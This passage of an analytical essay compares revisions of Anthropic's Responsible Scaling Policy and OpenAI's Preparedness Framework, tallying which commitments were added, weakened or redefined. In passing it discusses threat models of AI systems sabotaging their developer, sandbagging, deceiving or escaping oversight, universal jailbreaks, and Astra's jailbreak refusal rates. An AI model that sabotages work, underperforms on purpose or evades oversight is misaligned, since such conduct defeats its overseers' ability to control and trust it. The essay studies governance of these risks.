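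The fifth change softened the promise about ASL-4. Anthropic had originally promised to write the ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. In Version 2.0, it promised to add thresholds for ASL-4 and to check a model against them before deploying it under ASL-3, so training could come first.

### Version 2.1 and the promise about the next level

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped that promise altogether, in an amendment that also added a threshold and made others more precise. The new threshold, CBRN-4, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons programme. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet described.

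Anthropic also split the AI research threshold in two, making some requirements stricter and others looser. Version 2.0 had required at least ASL-3 security for any model that crossed the threshold, and warned that protection against state-level thieves would probably be necessary. After the split, a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress needs at least ASL-4 security. A model that can only automate an entry-level researcher needs ASL-3 security, and the warning about states is gone. But Anthropic also turned an expectation for this lower tier into a requirement. It must now make a documented case that it has reduced the risk from models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level.

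Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because thresholds don't come grouped in neat levels and the rule would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. The summary on Anthropic's website calls the amendment "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

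The argument from complexity is weak because Anthropic could have kept the promise without any levels, by writing the tests for each higher threshold before training a model that might reach the lower one. The new wording still requires Anthropic to look ahead, but "reconsider" doesn't oblige it to produce any particular test.

The difference mattered on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out the same day that Anthropic had still not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations". Both are right about the text. Anthropic had described the dangerous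 abilities and concluded that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4, but it had not committed in advance to the tests behind that conclusion. A company that chooses its tests after seeing the model can more easily choose ones the model will do well on.

### Version 2.2 and the insider footnote

Eight days before that release, Anthropic had rewritten the footnote on insiders in the ASL-3 security standard. The new version calls insiders "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. All other insiders are "basic" regardless of their hacking skill, which makes the term "sophisticated" misleading. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers that the standard covers, but the footnote now excludes sophisticated insiders, who are in the best position to steal a model.

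By then Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 for some time. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put the stronger protections on its next top model whether or not they proved necessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. The amendment changed a security standard just before Anthropic first applied it.

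The day after the release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its requirements (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). Greenblatt noted that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had the relevant access, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. The exclusion could also weaken protection against attackers the requirements still cover. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't withstand a dishonest employee may also struggle to stop a hacker using that employee's login.

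Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the harms it feared most were more likely to happen without the theft of a model. For the weapons threshold, it feared large numbers of people using a model without working safeguards. It argued that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which requires no theft.

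The argument is reasonable about probabilities but leaves out what could follow a theft. A thief who leaks the weights gives everyone an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. Greenblatt similarly argued that weights stolen for other motives could spread, and added that a rival could use a stolen research model to speed up its own work. The ASL-3 standard also has to hold until a model reaches the next threshold, by which time the weights could be far more valuable than those of Opus 4.

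Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had fallen short of the old standard, since a company that already met it would have had little reason to change it. This suspicion is fair but unproven because, as Greenblatt acknowledged, Anthropic might have met the standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's announcement of the new safeguards, lists more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights, which makes theft by a lone insider harder. Anthropic also promised further work against "more sophisticated insider threats". It therefore still had some protection against these insiders, although its policy no longer required that protection to be strong.

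### How much was addition

There are fifteen changes if each changelog heading for version 2.0 counts once and the two threshold changes in version 2.1 count separately. The promise to reconsider thresholds doesn't count as an addition because it replaces only part of the promise that Anthropic dropped.

| Version | Changes | Added | Weakened or removed | Redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
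| 2.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 4 (27%) | 6 (40%) | 5 (33%) |

About a quarter of the listed changes are pure additions. Including the five changes missing from the changelog of version 2.0 lowers that share to 4 of 20, or 20 percent, and raises the share weakened or removed to half. The count depends on how changes are grouped, since the "accountability" heading covers several new duties. Counting five of them separately would give 8 additions among 19 listed changes, or 42 percent. Even on that count, Anthropic changed its policy more by revising old obligations than by adding new ones.

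### Learning or lower demands

Version 2.0's rules on testing best support the view that Anthropic learned from experience. Anthropic had tried the three-month interval and the sixfold buffer, found problems with both, and published its shortfalls. It also followed the requirement to prove that a model is safely below a threshold when it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it, and it accepted the burden of doing so.

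For replication and distillation, Anthropic had reassessed a risk rather than tried out a rule. Its reasons are plausible, but the changelog gives no evidence for them beyond the company's own judgement. The change to the promise about the next level is harder to defend as learning, because Anthropic described a problem that called for new wording but responded with a vaguer commitment.

The insider footnote looks most like a lowered requirement. Anthropic cited no test, incident or failed attempt that had changed its mind. Its argument about jailbreaks and theft was already available in 2023, when it first made weight security central to ASL-3, and the difference by May 2025 was that the standard was about to apply.

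## Replacing the whole text: Anthropic's version 3

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic edited the RSP clause by clause and kept its central rule that a model with a dangerous ability needs matching safeguards before work on it continues. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that design and published version 3.0 without a redline. The new version kept much of the old governance section, including anonymous reporting and the limits on non-disparagement contracts, but replaced the general promise to pause with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do.

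### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 opens with a three-column table covering four capability thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning regardless of what its rivals do.

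| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New kinds of such weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; propose policies on the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
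| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Security research, central logs, alignment tests, red-teaming and reviewed reports | Strong arguments covering top-tier states, malicious insiders and AI systems with dangerous goals |

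SL4 is the second-highest level on a security scale from RAND, a US research organisation. GovAI describes it as protection against state-level attackers who want to steal model weights.

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, though it offers no guarantee. It doesn't say the same about new weapons, and for automated research it says it can't guarantee safety on its own. Its plans therefore fall short of its recommendations at the two most dangerous thresholds, which correspond roughly to the ones where version 2.2 had referred to the still undefined ASL-4 safeguards. The gap can be wide, as the treatment of insiders shows. In May 2025 Anthropic had excused itself from guarding against employees with access to model weights. The new recommendation for automated research, which no company has to follow, covers insiders "up to and including the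 company's CEO".

The firmest promise in Anthropic's own column is to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. GovAI counts this as a unilateral commitment and notes that the rewrite lowered no safeguard already in place. But a footnote weakens this promise by describing the column as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. There, Anthropic promises to keep its practices consistent with its public statements or to report noteworthy changes. On that reading, it could weaken an ASL-3 measure and still comply by disclosing the change, as long as it tried hard not to raise the risk significantly.

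GovAI notes that Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with cyberattacks, which had still been under assessment. Anthropic did not explain why. GovAI guesses that the company no longer thought these risks were likely to end in catastrophe. If so, OpenAI saw cyberattacks differently, since it paused work on Astra that summer over its ability to carry them out.

### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and outside reviewers

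Anthropic moved its concrete plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. One goal concerned the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to become at least as good at finding holes in them as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It had "moderate confidence" of managing this by January 2027, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* it did so in October 2026. The company will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it can't reach it, but it faces only some embarrassment if it misses one.

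Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Under the old policy, it had to show that a model met a standard. In a Risk Report, it estimates how much risk remains and explains whether the benefits justify it, so it can proceed even if it finds that the risk is high. The reports also cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally if they pose significant extra risk. GovAI knows of no other frontier company that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. If the argument for proceeding relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

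Version 3 requires outside review only for heavily redacted reports on models past the automated-research threshold. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish disagreements, but cannot stop a release. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required a review and that it was running pilots. GovAI says the company will be "grading its own homework" until independent reviewers exist.

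### Promises that depend on competitors

The new promises to delay are in an appendix, and they apply only to models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

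If competitors are close, Anthropic promises to delay only where it has strong evidence that all of them can make that kind of argument for their own models. In that case, it will match or exceed their level of safety. Third, if a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

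These promises leave out the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless rival is close behind. One such rival is enough to release it from the duty to match the careful ones. Suppose four competitors are close and each has a 70 percent chance of being able to show that its models are safe. If those chances are independent, all four will manage it 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24 percent of the time. (In practice companies copy one another, which would raise the figure.)

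The duty to delay requires "clear" or "strong" evidence, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which case applies. Without that evidence the duty does not apply, just as when a rival is careless. GovAI describes the result as a change of baseline. The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if rivals were lax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind.

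### The promise to pause in four versions

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that could help a well-funded team of experts design a new pandemic weapon but can't automate AI research. Anthropic's filters and security would stop ordinary criminals but not hackers working for a state. The table shows what four versions of the RSP would require, first if no rival is near the same ability and then if a rival with weaker safeguards is about to reach it.

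| Version | Operative words | No rival is near | A careless rival is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" | Pause until it has defined and met the next level of safeguards | The same, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 | "not to train or deploy" without adequate safeguards | Hold the model back until the safeguards, or equally good interim measures, are in place | It may lower the safeguards if it admits the danger and presses for regulation |
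| 3.0 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Extend ASL-3 protections and explain the risk; no duty to pause | The same, with approval by the Board and Trust if the rival is a major part of the argument |
| 3.1 | "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0, and consider a pause | As in 3.0, and consider a pause |

Version 1.0's wording came closest to an automatic rule, though Anthropic would have had to write the ASL-4 measures before anyone could say whether it had met them. Version 2.2 gave the company more ways to continue. Anthropic could use faster, simpler measures that gave the same assurance as the required ones, and the competitor footnote allowed it to use weaker ones. It still had to stop if neither option applied.

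Version 3.0 removed that last step for a weapons model. Anthropic would not have to wait even if it had a commanding lead over every rival, because the appendix covers only models that can automate research. If the model in the example could also automate research and Anthropic had such a lead, it would have to delay until it had a strong argument for safety.

Version 3.1 added that the appendix does "not preclude" a pause in other circumstances, and that Anthropic would strongly consider one. Anthropic says it was always free to pause. The addition states an intention but creates no new obligation, because outsiders can't check whether executives strongly considered a pause.

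### Was the old promise unworkable?

Anthropic reports some successes from the framework's first two and a half years. It says that it developed better filters against weapons misuse to comply with its ASL-3 standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But it thought the higher levels would fail because the evidence about dangerous abilities was too ambiguous, governments had turned toward competitiveness, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

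The evidence about risk was ambiguous. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. But the old rule of applying the stronger safeguards when in doubt had worked for Claude Opus 4, because those safeguards were manageable. Anthropic's argument rests mainly on the burden of precaution, since ambiguity became intolerable only when precaution might mean a long pause.

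Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments. According to GovAI, part of the reasoning was that a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a very burdensome consequence. This seems to me the best argument for the rewrite, because a promise that distorts the measurement it depends on can leave everyone less informed.

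Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the automated-research threshold, and it still has an incentive to decide that it hasn't, because crossing can trigger outside review and a delay. Letting an independent body decide would have dealt with the problem more directly.

Anthropic supports its claim that one company can't meet the strictest requirements by quoting RAND's view that SL5, the top level of security, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. But Anthropic's own table recommends roughly SL4 for the next thresholds. RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 is also beyond a company that wants to move quickly, though it may be.

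Version 2.2 already had a footnote for the case where a lone pause would help careless rivals, so that argument is weaker as a reason for this particular change than it is in general. Anthropic nevertheless describes its previous policy as requiring safeguards "without regard to" what other developers did, which makes the old text sound more rigid than it was. GovAI replies that relying on the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own model added. It would rather Anthropic change the policy openly than rely on the footnote or pause and lose its place at the frontier.

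Version 3.0 goes further than that footnote. Anthropic can now be the first to build a model that helps with new weapons, and it has no duty to wait for anyone. The argument about competition doesn't justify this.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned commitments that people had relied on. Mowshowitz accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the rule later, but argues that people should trust a company less if it makes a promise, benefits from it and then withdraws it, even if withdrawing it was right.

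Anthropic says in its defence that the RSP was always a living document. This is true of the text, since every version had a procedure for amendments, but Mowshowitz's evidence is mostly about what employees said. When a critic complained that the first RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast.

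Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes much of this. Thomas writes that the first version and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism". Thomas adds that staff could see discussion of something like version 3 as early as January 2025. Anthropic was therefore considering a replacement for more than a year while the old promise was still public, but the Board approved the change only shortly before publication.

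It is harder to establish how much anyone relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, told Thomas that Anthropic had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to hard regulation. Thomas agreed that the RSP had helped somewhat with recruitment but doubted that it had made regulation worse, since the original aim was to test rules that governments could later adopt. Nobody in the exchange cited a law that failed because of the RSP.

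The two sides disagree less about the rewrite than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still holds the company responsible for making the promise. Anthropic followed its own procedure, since it had the right to amend the policy. But the critics have the stronger argument when they say employees shouldn't have described a rule the company could amend as binding.

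### Honesty and the example to others

Researchers at GovAI at first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was very likely to pause, so they saw a smaller loss in the rewrite than other critics did. They also valued the Risk Reports, but they still worried about the example the rewrite set for other companies. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its own framework six months later but gave a different reason, so this is at best weak evidence of imitation.

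Honesty about constraints also doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little in place of the pause. GovAI suggests that the company could have guaranteed minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the Board to approve the release of models above a certain ability. Neither would have put it at much of a disadvantage to competitors. GovAI adds that a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation.

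Events in November 2026 tested several of these arguments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for legislation and announced that the company would delay its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay could grow if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up.

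The delay supports Anthropic's claim that dropping the promise didn't mean it would never pause. It also weakens the company's case for dropping the promise entirely. Anthropic held back on its own while rivals were free to continue, so it could evidently have kept a modest unilateral commitment.

Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost. Six weeks probably doesn't qualify, and investors didn't treat the news as costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped. The pause on general release has no fixed end and could become a better test.

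### The amendments that followed

Anthropic amended version 3.0 three times by the end of May 2026, before the July changes in version 3.4. Only one of the three amendments consisted of additions and stronger rules, although a company can start adding again once it has replaced the whole text.

Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, and Anthropic's changelog describes the changes as "mostly clarificatory". Besides the sentence on pausing and a new definition of the automated-research threshold, the update changed how Anthropic checks its Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had said that "separate internal reviewers" would give comprehensive feedback. Anthropic now promises only to solicit such feedback, and adds that it may use the comments to improve the report, which is sensible. But it also removed the word "separate", so the reviewers no longer have to be different people from whoever wrote the report.

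A smaller edit changed which unreleased models a report must cover. Version 3.0 required reports to cover internal models that were significantly riskier than Anthropic's public ones, while version 3.1 changed the comparison to models in an earlier report. Anthropic could now leave out a powerful internal model if an earlier report had covered a similar one. But if it had released a stronger public model since the last report, it might have to cover an internal model that version 3.0 would have left out.

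Version 3.2, from 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. The Trust can now request an outside review of any Risk Report, even when the model and the redactions wouldn't require one. It must also approve the reviewers, where previously Anthropic only had to consult it, and it receives regular briefings. These changes tighten the policy, but the review can stay private and the reviewers still can't block a release. Mowshowitz, writing before this amendment, saw little reason to put much faith in the Trust, given its composition and Anthropic's past actions.

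Version 3.3, from 26 May, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Originally, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team, such as a moderately resourced one with expert support, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could carry out the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world it would otherwise need.

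This makes the threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. A model that cut a team's work from three years to one, but still left it needing a leading specialist, could have met the old definition but would not meet the new one. However, the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, since comparable consequences are enough. Current models seem likelier to speed up experts than to replace them from start to finish, so the looser part will probably matter first. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a service that tracks company documents, reports that Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but helping an expert and replacing one are too different for the change to be called that.

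The same version narrowed the duty to analyse individual models between Risk Reports. Before, a public release needed its own analysis if it was significantly more capable than the models in the latest report. Now it needs one only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. Suppose a June report covers model A, and Anthropic releases a much stronger model B in July with a published risk analysis. A slightly stronger model C in August would have needed an analysis under the old rule but doesn't under the new one. The loss is small, because models released without an analysis don't count in later comparisons.

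The table codes these changes using a middle reading. It omits some changes in terminology and the sentence on pausing, which created no obligation that anyone could check.

| Version | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Definition of the automated-research threshold | Redefined |
| 3.1 | Internal feedback on Risk Reports | Weakened |
| 3.1 | Which unreleased models a report covers | Redefined |
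| 3.2 | Trust may request an outside review | Added |
| 3.2 | Trust must approve the reviewers | Strengthened |
| 3.2 | Regular briefings for the Trust | Added |
| 3.3 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Redefined |
| 3.3 | Analysis of single models between reports | Weakened |

Two of the eight changes, or 25 percent, are pure additions. With the five changes in version 3.4, the share is 3 of 13, or 23 percent, close to the 27 percent for the listed changes of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic did not switch to mostly adding text after it replaced the old version. It added oversight by the Trust and kept revising the definitions and coverage rules that determine when its obligations apply.

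## New documents beside the old one: OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic has made most of its changes inside the RSP, where readers can compare one version with the next. OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework only once, in April 2025. Since then it has published a second framework for legal purposes and used blog posts to announce its strictest rules for dangerous models. Comparing only the two versions of the Preparedness Framework would miss everything OpenAI has changed in the twenty months since that revision.

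### What OpenAI cut and added in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if all of those ratings were high or lower.

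The changelog of version 2 has twelve entries, one of which explains ideas without changing an obligation. On a middle reading, three of the other eleven (27 percent) are pure additions, which is close to the shares in Anthropic's amendments. The table below compares the two texts directly and includes some changes missing from the changelog.

| Subject | Beta | Version 2 | Label | In the changelog? |
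|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Left to other policies | Removed | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Studied, not tracked | Weakened | Yes |
| Escape and self-copying | Critical, so it could stop development | Studied, not tracked | Weakened | Only in general terms |
| Helping completely untrained people make known weapons | Critical | No longer a trigger for Critical | Weakened | No |
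| Critical ability in cyberattacks | Exploits for "all software projects" | Exploits for many well-defended critical systems | Strengthened | No |
| Baseline for help with biological and chemical weapons | No fixed date | Tools available in 2021 | Strengthened | No |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | When OpenAI's forecasts justify them | Weakened | No |
| Outside audits of test results | Required | Outside tests if warranted and feasible | Weakened | No |
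| Safety drills | At least yearly | None | Removed | Yes |
| A rival's unsafe model | No exception | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | Weakened | Yes |
| Reports on safeguards | None | Required for High models | Added | Yes |
| Protection against a misaligned model in internal use | No specific rule at High | Required for large-scale use at High in cybersecurity | Added | Only in general terms |

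Two of the five changes missing from the changelog made the framework stricter, so OpenAI didn't leave out only unfavorable changes. The old wording on cyberattacks set the threshold too high, since nobody could show that a model can break all software. OpenAI applied the new wording to Astra in 2026. The fixed 2021 baseline also prevents the threshold from rising as older AI models make dangerous knowledge easier to find.

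The change to testing during training is harder to defend. OpenAI replaced a fixed trigger for testing with its own judgement. It explained elsewhere in version 2 that models now improve without as much new training, which makes compute a poor signal of danger, but that is a reason to add other triggers. In the changelog, OpenAI also promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities. The beta called for tests on models fine-tuned (given extra training) for the misuse being tested, but version 2 mentions such fine-tuning only as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release.

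### Two levels and no final score

OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its practical work. That is a strange thing to say about medium, which had been the limit for releasing a model. But OpenAI had also abandoned the scoring method that gave medium its purpose. Under the beta, it would run the same tests with and without safeguards and see whether the score fell. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed, with good reason, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if an attacker can quickly get around the refusals.

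Version 2 instead requires a Safeguards Report on how each kind of harm could happen and how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own staff, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new text, praises its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the review objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how certain it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because the new assessment is better than the old test, which was a bad one, but no longer has a pass mark.

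### Why persuasion left the framework

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Risks that don't meet all these criteria may become Research Categories. OpenAI promises to study these risks, develop tests for them and publish summaries where feasible. The categories include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and several risks that OpenAI tracked under the beta.

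OpenAI didn't make persuasion a Research Category in version 2. When it announced that version, it said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. In the framework itself, it argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria for severe harm.

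A critic replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this can't be true of the highest level in the beta, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The critic argued that no response by society could deal with such a model, and that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks before they become problems.

The critic is right about the highest level, Critical. In the beta, OpenAI described a model at that level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, which sounds severe by any definition. OpenAI's argument works better for ordinary political propaganda, where the harm builds slowly and depends on how platforms and voters respond. OpenAI could have kept the Critical threshold and moved everything below it to other policies.

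### The clause on rivals

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It must then judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 competitor footnote, which could apply before a rival had crossed a threshold and didn't require Anthropic to stay safer than the rival.

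The minimum still depends on the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of some kind of attack and a rival's stop 40 percent. OpenAI could lower its own to any level above 40 percent, as long as it judged that the overall danger would hardly change.

Under a less conspicuous passage that may matter more, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards. OpenAI doesn't have to say publicly how much this influenced a decision, so it might accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without using the clause.

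### The team that disappeared from the text

The beta gave a Preparedness team the job of running tests, forecasting risks and sending monthly reports to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. Version 2 assigns no duties to such a team and doesn't mention monthly reports. The changelog describes the governance changes as a clarification.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed. Disbanding the team would have violated the procedure in the beta but not the one in version 2.

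### A second framework for legal duties

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. This is a clear example of layering, since OpenAI added a new framework without removing anything from the old one.

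OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on how much computing power went into training. It applies mainly to released models, but also to internal ones in some cases where a model might evade oversight. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, and OpenAI can use it to go beyond the law. The newer framework also covers smaller harms, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 300 people would therefore count under that framework but not under the Preparedness Framework, whose threshold is in the thousands.

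| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers, the upper two close to High and Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers, the upper two close to High and Critical |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Covered, but with no specific thresholds |
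| AI improving itself | High and Critical thresholds | Part of "loss of control" |
| Deceiving or escaping human oversight | Research Categories | Part of "loss of control", with three mostly exploratory tiers |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Covered, with no tiers |

Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so part of what OpenAI dropped as "persuasion" in 2025 came back a year later in a weaker form. The beta had four levels of persuasive ability, and reaching the third could block a model's release. OpenAI now calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A coder would label persuasion "removed" after comparing only the two versions of the Preparedness Framework, but "weakened" after reading all of OpenAI's frameworks.

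The second framework has better rules for recording changes. It requires OpenAI to publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of a material update. The Preparedness Framework requires a review at least once a year but sets no deadline for publishing an amendment and doesn't require a changelog, though OpenAI provided one for version 2. The second framework refers readers to an appendix of the first for details of how the company decides on releases, so rewriting either could require changing the other.

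### How the framework handled Astra

The beta included a hypothetical case much like Astra's. In it, the Preparedness team discovers a better way to prompt models and forecasts that one of them will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training that model until safeguards bring its score down to High, and outside auditors confirm the result, if OpenAI can find qualified ones.

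In August 2026 OpenAI had much less warning. Its doubts about Astra came from a few days of test results, and it announced them on 7 August, the day after reaching its conclusion. It began testing its safeguards more heavily, arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements.

Version 2 contains little guidance on what should happen next. It lists detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones, and its main instruction for a Critical model is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In version 2, OpenAI also stated an expectation, though not a promise, that it would update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not do so.

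It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold but that some training and testing met the new requirements. Read literally, "halt further development" would have required OpenAI to stop all of this training. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet classified Astra as Critical, or that the new controls already amounted to a Critical standard. Version 2 doesn't settle this, because it doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard or say who must approve it.

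On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical. In the same post, OpenAI said safeguards for such a model must prevent attackers from using it to break into well-defended systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. It also concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders therefore learned on a single day that the model needed a higher standard, what the standard was, and that OpenAI believed Astra met it.

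The evidence for that conclusion was substantial but hard to judge, because version 2 doesn't specify what refusal rate would be high enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. If each attempt succeeded independently 8.5 percent of the time, someone who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting at least one past the refusals. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals, including filters and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported the restrictions on access and OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

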